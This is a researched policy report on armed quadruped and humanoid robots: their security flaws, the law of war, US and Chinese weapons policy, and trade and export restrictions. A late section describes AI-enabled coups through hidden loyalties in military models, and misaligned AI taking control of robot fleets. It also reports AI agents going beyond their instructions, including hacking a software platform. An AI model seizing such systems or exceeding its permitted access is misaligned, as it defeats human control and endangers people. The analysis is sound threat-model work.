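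American robots have similar problems. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cyber security agency, describes three flaws in the robot, which Ghost sells mainly to armed forces and governments. The worst could let an outsider take full control of it. A second notice with the same title, INCIBE (2026), describes three more flaws in a later version of the control app, including one that could let an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and stop them from regaining control. Neither notice reports a fix.

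An enemy who got onto the network of a soldier's robot could stop it in a doorway or turn it round, which could be worse for the soldier than spying through the camera. If the robot was armed and its trigger used the same system, the enemy might also gain control of the weapon. The FCC restricted foreign-made robots partly because of the risks of surveillance and remote seizure, but buying an American robot does not remove either risk.

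A new database of published robot flaws suggests that failure to fix them is a problem across the industry. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of its 255 records specific to robots describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in. Only about half of the 255 (127) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90 percent for AI software. These counts include only published flaws, so they are a poor way to compare makers. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable.

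### Carelessness or a backdoor?

A careless flaw is an opening that the maker left by mistake, while a deliberate backdoor is one that someone added to get in without the owner's knowledge. The two can be hard to tell apart, because anyone who builds a backdoor has good reason to make it look like a mistake.

The Go1's remote access service is the most disputed case. The notice from AHA! classifies it as hidden functionality because Unitree neither documented it nor asked owners to agree to it. Unitree says that a backdoor requires concealment and intent, and that the Go1 had neither. It says that any owner who logged in could see the files, and that the service was meant to demonstrate remote control.

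The argument about concealment is weak. Few customers search a robot's files, so almost all owners can be unaware of a program that an engineer would easily find. The argument about intent is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Makris told Axios that the cause could simply be "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, called it an "intentional" breach of national security, but the published findings do not establish that.

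The wider record makes carelessness a more likely explanation. DJI, Shark and Ghost all left serious openings, and nobody seriously suggests that Ghost wanted outsiders to control its military customers' robots. Unitree also pays people who report flaws, which a company that wanted to keep them all would be unlikely to do. However, Unitree could close the openings that researchers find and keep others, so this evidence can't rule out a backdoor.

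The distinction affects how far an owner can rely on a repair. If the maker was careless, a good update solves the problem. If the maker is dishonest, or its government can compel it to help, a clean inspection doesn't guarantee that the next update will be safe. Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep Unitree robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. This gives some protection in either case, but it may make the robot less useful and cut it off from updates that fix known flaws.

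## Should robots like these carry weapons?

The best reasons for arming a robot involve keeping people out of dangerous rooms, and nearly all of them apply equally to a robot whose gun a soldier fires by remote control. The legal objections mostly concern robots that choose their own targets. But remote control does not address the concerns that armed robots make force too easy to use, or that they could give a few people an army that never refuses an order.

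### The case for arming

Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, argues that humanoids could keep troops out of city fighting and buildings where ambushes are common. (Accounts differ on whether his company's trials in Ukraine have already involved weapons.) According to The Business Standard's *Could humanoid robots become the next soldiers on the battlefield?*, Pathak insists that people should remain responsible for decisions to kill, but accepts that some situations might call for an autonomous response. That exception could cover many cases, because ambushes and lost radio links are common in such buildings.

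The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave the argument a stricter form in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that if a military task is justified, a commander who can carry it out just as well without exposing a soldier to lethal risk has a duty to do so. Strawser was defending drones flown by human pilots, and the duty applies only if the safer method is no less just. An army therefore can't use it to justify a robot that saves soldiers by shooting more bystanders. The argument also doesn't show that the robot needs a gun, because an unarmed quadruped that walks in first and finds the ambush already removes much of the danger.

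The roboticist Ronald Arkin claimed in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot at a sudden movement because waiting could be fatal, but a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed a threat. Arkin also cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

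A simple sum shows how much holding fire could matter. Let p be the probability that the person in view is about to attack, L the loss if the attack happens, and H the harm of killing someone harmless. Shooting does less expected harm than waiting only if pL is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H ÷ (H + L)

For a soldier alone in the room who values both lives equally, L = H and the threshold is 50 percent. US transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, nearly 90 times the price of a $150,000 robot. With those figures, the threshold for a robot alone in the room is about 99 percent. But if two soldiers follow the robot through the door, L is 2H and the threshold falls to 33 percent. The laws of war don't permit killing on the basis of this calculation, but it shows that Arkin's advantage depends on keeping soldiers well behind the robot. In the Chinese building-clearing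 study, robots and troops work together, which would remove much of the advantage.

An operator who is in no danger can still feel great pressure to fire. The crew of the American drone that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021 were safe, but the military believed that the car they hit was carrying a bomb to the airport, where it would have killed other people. However, an operator who is safe and has no comrades nearby can be as patient as Arkin's robot, so Arkin's argument supports remote control at least as well as it supports autonomy.

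Supporters also say that armed robots could be more precise, as Politis' *Robot Soldiers?* reports. Suppose four civilians are sheltering in a building held by enemy fighters. A bomb that destroys the building would kill all four. A team of robots with a 20 percent chance of wrongly killing each civilian would kill 0.8 of them on average. The laws of war require attackers, where feasible, to choose weapons that minimize civilian harm, so an army that owned such robots might have a duty to use them.

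The answer depends on what the army would have done without the robots. If it would have sent well-trained soldiers, or waited for the fighters to surrender, using robots may kill more civilians. If robots are so convenient that the army attacks five buildings instead of bombing one, the expected toll is four again. Robots also aren't necessarily less destructive than bombs. In Ukraine's plan for the school in Kupiansk, one of the ground robots carried thermobaric rockets, which kill with blast and heat throughout an enclosed space.

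### What the laws of war require

Three rules in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions are especially hard for a robot to apply. China has ratified the addition. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic rules as binding.

The rule of distinction allows soldiers to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt soldiers must treat a person as a civilian. A model trained on millions of pictures may be very good at recognising a rifle, but it would also have to judge what the person is doing, and often why, because a shopkeeper may keep a rifle for protection and a fighter may have put his down.

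Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that AI can calculate the probability of each explanation for a person's actions but can't judge intent, and that more data won't remove this limit. Ramos's examples come from city fighting, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. The models that run general-purpose robots can also fail after small changes to the scene, which an enemy would make on purpose.

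Ramos's own experience is good evidence that close combat is hard to interpret, but weaker evidence that a machine could never interpret it as well as a person. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to place the enemy in the same spot. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Good human judgement had failed despite excellent information, and Ramos accepts that an AI system might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports.

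The rule of proportionality makes an attack unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate part of this, such as how far fragments will fly. But the advantage of taking a particular stairwell depends on the wider plan, and may disappear within minutes if another unit gets through elsewhere. There is also no agreed way to weigh military advantage against civilian lives, so developers have no set of correct answers to train a model on. A commander can do some of the weighing in advance, for instance by forbidding the robot to use grenades or shoot through walls, but this stops working when the robot meets something the commander did not expect, such as a family in the cellar.

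Soldiers must also spare anyone who surrenders, or who is unconscious or too badly wounded to fight. The Red Cross has cautioned that autonomous weapons may not reliably recognise surrender, according to Reuters, because it can depend on context, conduct and intent. A white flag is easy to recognise, but it is harder to tell whether a man who drops his rifle and keeps walking is surrendering, and some fighters fake surrender to get close. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, but a person was watching through the cameras.

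Because of these difficulties, the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't adequately predict, and any that target people. It holds that the laws of war place duties on people, who can't meet them without knowing roughly what a weapon will strike. It would allow other autonomous weapons if a person could intervene and if there were limits on their targets, the area and time in which they operate, and the situations in which armies use them. The proposed ban on targeting people would cover a rifle-carrying robot that selected which people to shoot in a building, however accurate it was.

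Arkin disagrees on that last point. He argues that if robots did become more careful than soldiers, civilians they would have spared would die under a permanent ban. He has therefore supported a moratorium until robots meet that standard. But a realistic test of whether they meet it would need frightened civilians, wounded fighters and people pretending to be either.

### A wounded man moves his hand

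Suppose a quadruped with a rifle enters a dark room. Its thermal camera shows a man lying on the floor with a leg wound, moving his right hand towards his waist. He may be reaching for a grenade, pressing on a second wound or trying to show that his hand is empty. The law protects him if he is too badly hurt to defend himself, not merely wounded, or if he clearly shows that he is surrendering. He loses that protection if he commits a hostile act, so whether the robot may lawfully shoot him depends on what he is doing with his hand.

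| | Remote operator | Robot that asks first | Robot that does not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the movement | a person, from video | software, then a person | software |
| Time before a shot | a second or more, plus the link delay | much the same, or less if the operator approves by habit | a fraction of a second |
| If the radio link fails | no shot | no shot, unless the designers chose otherwise | a shot is still possible, and nobody can stop it |
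| Likely mistake | the operator misreads a poor picture | the operator approves the software's error | nobody corrects the software's error |

The delay depends on the link. A local radio may add little, but sending the picture and the command through a high-orbit communications satellite takes about half a second in total, before any processing. The man could throw a grenade in the time an operator needs to notice the hand, think and shoot. The army may lose a robot if the robot is alone, but if soldiers are standing in the doorway, they may die. Protecting them is the strongest reason for letting the robot fire without an operator's approval.

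The robots differ more when the radio link fails, which can happen because walls block the signal or the enemy may be jamming it. The remotely controlled robot and the robot that asks both become useless as weapons, so the wounded man is safe from them. But an army that loses many robots this way will be tempted to let them fire when the link drops. The Pentagon foresaw this in 2012. The first version of its policy on autonomous weapons required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not pick new targets after losing contact.

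The value of making the robot ask for permission depends on how carefully the operator checks. Imagine 1,000 encounters like this one, in 20 of which the man really is reaching for a weapon. Suppose the software detects 95 percent of real threats and wrongly reports 5 percent of harmless movements as threats. It will report 19 real threats and 49 false ones. A robot that doesn't ask kills 49 harmless men. If it asks and the operator catches four in five false reports, about 10 harmless men die. If the operator catches only one in five, about 39 die, even though a human approved every shot.

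Experience suggests that operators often trust the machine. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile, and its crew shot the plane down, killing both men aboard. In *'Lavender'*, the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system picked out in Gaza. The Israeli army disputes this account and says analysts check each target independently. A person controlling several robots in a building may have less than 20 seconds to check each target.

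All three robots could carry a lamp and a loudspeaker. A lone robot could light up the room, tell the man to show his hands, and then wait. Arkin's argument supports this approach, which gives the man a chance to surrender, though he may be deaf from an explosion or not understand the language.

### What Washington and Beijing require

US policy does not clearly rule out any of these robots. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They also need legal review and realistic testing, and most need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. But a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

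Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is a reasonable argument for a policy that covers both ship defences that shoot down missiles and rifles on robot dogs, but the vagueness leaves an officer with no clear answer about the dark room.

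The line between the directive's categories is also uncertain. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive's examples are things like a particular formation of enemy tanks, so "any hostile soldier" is probably too broad. "The fighters in this building" has a clear boundary, but the robot would have to work out who belongs to the group, which is most of what the rule of distinction requires. If the Pentagon accepted such a group, a robot that needed no further approval to shoot could count as semi-autonomous and avoid the stricter review.

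Officials have described the policy as stricter than its text. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, said that the policy did not require a human in the loop and never used the phrase. Both statements could be true if the official meant current practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon. However, practice is easier to change than a written rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

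The policy is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires it to be reviewed every year. The Pentagon did not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, but does not specify when a person must approve a shot. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but that he would like Congress to make human judgement a legal requirement.

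Congress has enacted a provision on notifying lawmakers when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*). A Senate bill would go further and forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define those words either. Checking that such rules are followed takes staff, and the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

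China's public position sounds stricter. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026 the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. But he was answering a question about American demands on AI companies, so the statement was partly a criticism of a rival. The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the armed forces use its model for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

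Jiang did not define human control. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, China limited its concern to weapons that, among other criteria, cannot be stopped once started, which would exclude a robot with an off switch. Chinese scholars whose views Fudan University has published also favor a minimum agreement on "meaningful human control" of the most dangerous uses, rather than a total ban. Both governments say that people must stay in charge, but neither has published a rule that would settle whether a robot may shoot the man on the floor without a person's approval.

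### Who answers for a mistake?

If the man was only pressing on his wound, someone should answer for his death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that with a truly autonomous weapon there may be nobody we can fairly blame. The programmers did not choose this target and may have warned that the software makes mistakes. The commander did not know what the robot would do. Punishing the robot would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, because we owe it to our enemies that someone take responsibility for killing them.

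The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible, not the software, according to the official's statement to NOTUS. This is right as a statement of duty but harder to apply in court, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and a commander who sent in a robot that had passed its tests would usually have shown neither. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that has scattered by the time they arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one in a way that breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the officer who approved the original target is to blame.

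Human soldiers leave gaps in accountability too. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 strike in Kabul, although people had made every decision. A robot could make investigations easier, because it can record what its cameras saw and when someone pressed the button. Autonomy widens an existing gap, but an army could narrow it by naming in advance the officer who will answer for everything a particular robot does. Ramos describes telling his commander at once that the decision to fire had been his. An officer might be less willing to take responsibility for a robot's decision, and so might be slower to send one, which would be a good effect of the rule.

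### Does it make force easier to choose?

Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of these decisions would make killing easier, and that countries would then go to war more readily. This is plausible, because leaders who lose robots have to justify only the expense, not the deaths of soldiers. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke report survey experiments in which Americans were more willing to support the use of force with drones than with ground troops.

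Armed robots could make it easier for governments to go to war by putting fewer of their own soldiers at risk. Body armour and battlefield medicine also protect soldiers, and nobody wants soldiers to die so that politicians will hesitate. Easier force can also be good if it means that a country helps an ally it would otherwise have abandoned. But armour doesn't let a government fight with none of its own soldiers at risk, and the people in an invaded town have no say in the decision. It is hard to predict how far robots will lower the barrier to war. At present they need operators and repair crews within enemy range, and the drones that already let governments attack without risking a pilot are cheaper. Keeping robots under remote control doesn't solve the problem, because having a soldier operate them from a few kilometres away doesn't make it any harder for a leader to start a war.

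### Soldiers can refuse

In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this kind of check. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. If machines do the work, a leader needs very few people to cooperate.

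The report describes several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could order AI systems loyal to one person rather than to the law. Someone at a developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the armed forces later install. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup. A secret loyalty wouldn't have to reach the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out.

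Legged robots matter more to this argument than drones do. A drone can kill a minister, but a coup needs someone to hold the ministry, guard the television studios and arrest people in their homes. Until now, infantry have done this work. A robot that can climb stairs, open doors and handle prisoners could do it instead, but no current robot can do all three reliably.

History also gives reason to doubt how well soldiers' power to refuse orders works as a check. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and troops went on to kill protesters. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups succeed mainly when the plotters convince other officers that they have already won. If he is right, a few hundred loyal robots would not be enough for a coup while the rest of the army was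 human and undecided. But the robots might help the plotters look like winners, and Singh's point would matter less as more of the army became automated.

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to build military AI that obeys the law and refuses orders that would help someone seize power illegally. They also want it to come from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could not control every system. Current models are a poor starting point for this, since they refuse far fewer harmful requests when they control a simulated robot than they do in text.

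Armed forces may also not want a weapon that questions orders. The White House's memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, and for contracts ensuring that no company can disable a system troops depend on. The memorandum's definition of the chain of command refers to "a lawful objective", but somebody has to decide what is lawful, and in a coup the person giving the order will claim to be the lawful authority. Such contracts would also weaken another possible check, a supplier turning off its model. These terms have a good military reason, because troops could die if a company withdrew its software during a battle.

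### Robots as hands for an AI

A robot that can refuse orders might also refuse ones it should follow. Some researchers worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. At present, such a system could act mostly through computers and the people it persuaded. With control of a large fleet of general-purpose robots, it could also act physically, including by using armed force if the robots carried weapons.

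There is already evidence that AI systems sometimes go beyond their instructions. Reuters reports that an OpenAI agent hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and that Tencent has acknowledged unintended web browsing by agents on its systems. Neither case involved robots or a plan to take power, and most of the 2,818 attempts researchers recorded in the Tencent case failed or returned nothing useful. But an AI system could gain access to robots in similar ways, through their software updates or security flaws like those researchers have already found.

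The best objection is that an AI that seized today's fleets could not keep them running for long without people to charge and repair them. At two hours per battery, 10,000 G1s working round the clock would need up to 120,000 charges a day. People also have to replace worn hands and broken joints. The Business Standard reports that Foundation's current Phantom has no battery and can't stand up after a fall.

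The protection that comes from robots needing human upkeep will shrink. UBTech has shown a humanoid changing its own battery, and Foundation wants to produce up to 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. An AI might also get people to do the upkeep. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Hadshar and Davidson expect AI to direct human workers before robots replace them, and a technician who gets repair orders from a computer may not know who is behind them. Dependence on upkeep also gives little protection against a human coup, which might need the robots for only a day or two. For an armed robot, a simple precaution against both an AI takeover and a human coup is a trigger on a separate circuit, which the robot's own computer can't reach and a soldier has to close by hand. This would rule out robots that fire without human approval, but the trigger wouldn't work when the radio link was down.

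## Which restrictions exist, and what do they reach?

The broadest trade rule on these robots in December 2026 is the US ban on new foreign-made models, which keeps them from almost every American buyer except the federal government. Other rules limit what the Pentagon may buy and what companies may export, and several bills in Congress would add more. These measures depend on who made a robot, who is buying it, where it is going and sometimes what it is for. None contains a general ban on mounting weapons on robots.

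### The US ban on new foreign models

On 27 July 2026 a group of US security agencies sent the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) a formal finding that foreign-made robots pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC added them to its Covered List the next day. According to its notice (FCC, 2026), the law required it to do so once it had the finding. The agencies cited dependence on foreign suppliers as well as hacking and spying, which may be why the ban also covers robots from allied countries.

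The ban applies to "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices". K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) sets out the definition. A device has to meet all of these conditions:

- It can move over the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, following commands or its own sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
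- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for navigation, perception, data collection or remote control.

The ban clearly covers a 15 kg quadruped with lidar and Wi-Fi, even if a person steers it the whole time. It applies regardless of the number of legs, and also covers warehouse robots, delivery robots and the heavier robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. It excludes cars, drones, underwater vehicles and medical devices, which have their own rules. Robot arms bolted to a factory floor should also be excluded, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*.

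"Foreign-produced" has an unusual meaning here. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the FCC borrowed a test from the rules on buying American goods for the government. A robot escapes the ban only if its maker builds it in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. (Cooley (2026) gives the same figures, while K&L Gates puts the later one at 70 percent.)

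If a robot's components cost $10,000, more than $6,500 must be spent on American ones. Actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a quadruped's parts, so a company that imports them can't meet the threshold, even if it assembles the robot in the United States and buys every other part there. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. Ghost Robotics, which now gets its motors from South Korea, would have to make this calculation for any new model it wanted to sell to American police forces or companies.

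The test doesn't consider where a robot was designed. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, a robot that a foreign company designs but produces in the United States may be outside the ban. A Chinese company could therefore sell new models if it built them there from mostly American parts, though it would lose the low component prices that make its robots cheap. The FCC also did not list parts separately, so importers can still bring in a Chinese motor or battery on its own, and an American manufacturer can use it as long as the total stays under the limit.

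### Ways around the ban

A maker that fails the test can apply for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular robot or class of robots and which only the Pentagon can grant. According to Sidley, companies must apply by 1 January 2028 and disclose their owners, suppliers and the origin of the robot's design and software. They must also state how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. They then report on this plan every quarter, and a company that loses its approval can never apply again. Conventus Law describes the approvals as indefinite, unlike those for foreign-made internet routers.

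This is partly industrial policy, since a foreign maker with excellent security but no plans for an American factory would have a weak application. The Pentagon has full discretion and its decisions are final, so it is hard to predict how many robots it will approve.

The ban also leaves older models on the market. Unitree told investors that its main existing products were still authorised for sale in the United States, but that future ones might not be (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

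Those models will gradually become dated. The FCC's normal rules would have blocked even security updates to them, but on the day of the ban the FCC waived those rules until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers. The waiver does not cover hardware, so Unitree could fix a security hole in an approved robot but would need separate permission to give it a better motor, if that change required FCC clearance. The FCC could also withdraw the protection for older models. Pillsbury (2026) notes that the FCC has proposed ending imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it had previously approved.

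Another gap lets companies and laboratories import up to 4,000 units of an unauthorised device for research and development. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting this limit to 40 for foreign-made robots. A university laboratory rarely needs more than 40 robots, so the cut would matter more to a company that wants to run a large pilot programme under the research exception.

The security measure exempts federal agencies, whose purchases are governed by rules separate from the FCC's authority over equipment sales.

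### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its 1260H list of companies that it says support China's military. The Miami Herald's *Why Electric Cars And Robot Makers Are Being Linked To China's Military* puts the total at 188 entities, including the carmaker BYD and the online retailer Alibaba. The Pentagon had published an update about four months earlier and quickly withdrawn it without explanation, according to Feedbagel's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to list of Chinese military*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

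To list a company, the Pentagon must find that it operates directly or indirectly in the United States. It must also find that the company either has sufficient ties to the PLA or contributes to China's defence industry through military-civil fusion. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) notes that affiliation with China's industry ministry can count towards the second finding. That ministry gave Unitree its "Little Giant" status and put its founder on the national standards committee. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* points out that the Pentagon doesn't have to publish its evidence, so we don't know whether it relied on either fact. Alibaba and the drug services company WuXi AppTec have sued to get off the list.

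The listing mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchases. The Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) says that from 30 June 2027 the Pentagon also may not buy a listed company's products through someone else. Morrison Foerster gives 2026 for both steps, but the 2023 law behind them sets the dates a year apart. That law exempts components, so buying another company's robot with a Unitree motor inside would not break it.

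If these rules had existed in 2023, the US Army could not have ordered Go2s directly from Unitree without a waiver. A university, a shop or a city police force can still buy from a company on the list. The listing doesn't stop Americans from selling to Unitree either, although the Commerce Department has treated an earlier Pentagon list as a warning sign that exporters should investigate. The US Treasury could also put Unitree on a separate list that bars Americans from trading a company's shares.

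### Bills in Congress

Four bills would add to these rules. None had become law by early December, as far as public records show.

| Bill | Progress | What it would stop | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence bill, section 163 | passed the House in July 2026 | Pentagon purchases of humanoids from China and other adversaries | quadrupeds without arms; all other buyers |
| GUARD Act | introduced in June 2026; committee hearing in July | probably, sales of new Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds | robots from allied countries |
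| American Security Robotics Act | introduced in March 2026 | federal purchase and use of Chinese ground robots; use of federal money for them | purchases with private, state or city money |
| Humanoid ROBOT Act | in a Senate committee since November 2025 | federal purchases of certain foreign humanoids | quadrupeds; other buyers |

Section 163 has advanced the furthest. The House passed the defence bill that contains it by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate must pass its own version before the two chambers negotiate a final text (MeriTalk). By mid-October, a Senate committee had approved a version, but the full Senate had not (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The final law could change or drop Section 163.

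The June text of section 163, on the legislation site Bill Sponsor, defines a humanoid by its arms, which must be "capable of dexterous manipulation", and doesn't mention legs. The definition would cover a humanoid on wheels but not a robot dog with a camera, even though the Chinese robots that American troops are known to have tested were quadrupeds. The Pentagon could still get a banned humanoid for security research if it kept the robot off its working networks.

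Events have partly overtaken the GUARD Act. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, says that the defence bill includes the Act's requirement for the Pentagon to start deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide (House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026)). Chen (2026), in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*, reports that the bill left commercial sales untouched. Both accounts can be true, because the required review would not itself restrict sales. Six days after the House vote, the FCC banned new models.

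The GUARD Act is narrower than the FCC's ban in applying only to "countries of concern", but it is wider in other ways. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (2026) also covers control software and companies that have joint ventures or technology licences with Chinese ones. The bill might therefore cover an American company that built robots to a licensed Chinese design, even if all its parts were American. A security agency would have a year to judge the risk and could clear the robots, but if it missed the deadline, the FCC would automatically have to list them all. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in July, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

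The U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* would most affect robots already in use. Federal agencies would have a year to stop operating Chinese ground robots, and after that nobody could use federal money, including research grants, to buy or run one. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State and Justice could make exceptions for purposes such as research or counter-terrorism, or for robots that can no longer exchange data with a Chinese company. The bill does not give this power to the National Science Foundation, which funds much American robotics research. According to NTD's *Senators Move to Ban Chinese Robots From Federal Government Use*, the bill has sponsors from both parties and a companion bill in the House. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the legislation.

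The Humanoid ROBOT Act covers only robots that have a human form and can understand spoken or written commands (U.S. Congress), so it arguably excludes a humanoid that takes orders only from a gamepad. According to BillTrack50 (2025), the bill would also have the government review investments from adversary countries in American humanoid technology.

### When an American robot needs an export licence

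An American exporter has to check what the product is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The first check depends heavily on what the product was designed to do. US law treats a robot designed to fire weapons as a military product, usually under the State Department's arms export rules. A quadruped designed to carry ammunition would probably fall under the Commerce Department's category for other military ground vehicles, crewed or uncrewed. Exporters need a licence to send goods in that category to most countries, though not to Canada and, since 2024, usually not to Britain or Australia.

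Export controls are much lighter for general-purpose quadrupeds. The main entry for robots on Commerce's control list covers those built to work among explosive munitions, survive very high radiation or operate above 30,000 metres. An ordinary inspection robot is not built for any of these conditions, so a company can usually ship it to most countries without a licence. An accessory can change this, because some high-performance thermal cameras need their own licence.

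An export can also need a licence because of who the buyer is. Under the rule on military end use, exporters need permission to send certain products to the armed forces of listed countries, including China and Cambodia. The rule also covers national police, intelligence services and anyone else whose work supports military uses. An American company that sold robots to a Chinese university's weapons laboratory could therefore need a licence, but this would also depend on the robot's classification, because the rule has applied only to specified products for China and Cambodia. The eCFR, the official online text of federal regulations, includes a separate restriction on sending microprocessors to military users.

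The Entity List applies to organisations that Commerce names, and exporters usually need a licence to send them even ordinary products that they could otherwise ship freely. In May 2025 all 24 members of the House committee on China asked the government to consider listing Unitree, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Robotics Firm Unitree May Belong on BIS Entity List, Other Lists* (2025). Commerce does not appear to have listed the company. It has listed at least one robot company, CloudMinds, which made humanoid service robots controlled through the internet. Commerce added CloudMinds in 2020 along with Harbin Institute of Technology, one of Unitree's customers.

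A listing would make it harder for Unitree to get American chips, but it would not stop Americans from buying Unitree's robots. It also wouldn't restrict published papers or freely available code, which US export rules generally do not cover. For example, nobody needed a licence to send a Chinese company the master's thesis on the Mini Cheetah's actuators, and the same applies to software that Nvidia has published for anyone to download.

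### The Wassenaar list and European rules

Much of the American control list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on a list of arms and dual-use goods to control. Members include the United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea and most European Union countries, but not China. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

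Wassenaar's military list includes robots "specially designed for military use". Its dual-use list has the same narrow entry for robots as the American one. It defines a robot as a mechanism that can position or orient materials, parts or tools in three dimensions, a definition that seems to come from factory machinery. A humanoid with working hands fits this definition, but it is debatable whether a quadruped without an arm does. This makes little practical difference at present, since neither would normally meet the entry's conditions on munitions, radiation or altitude.

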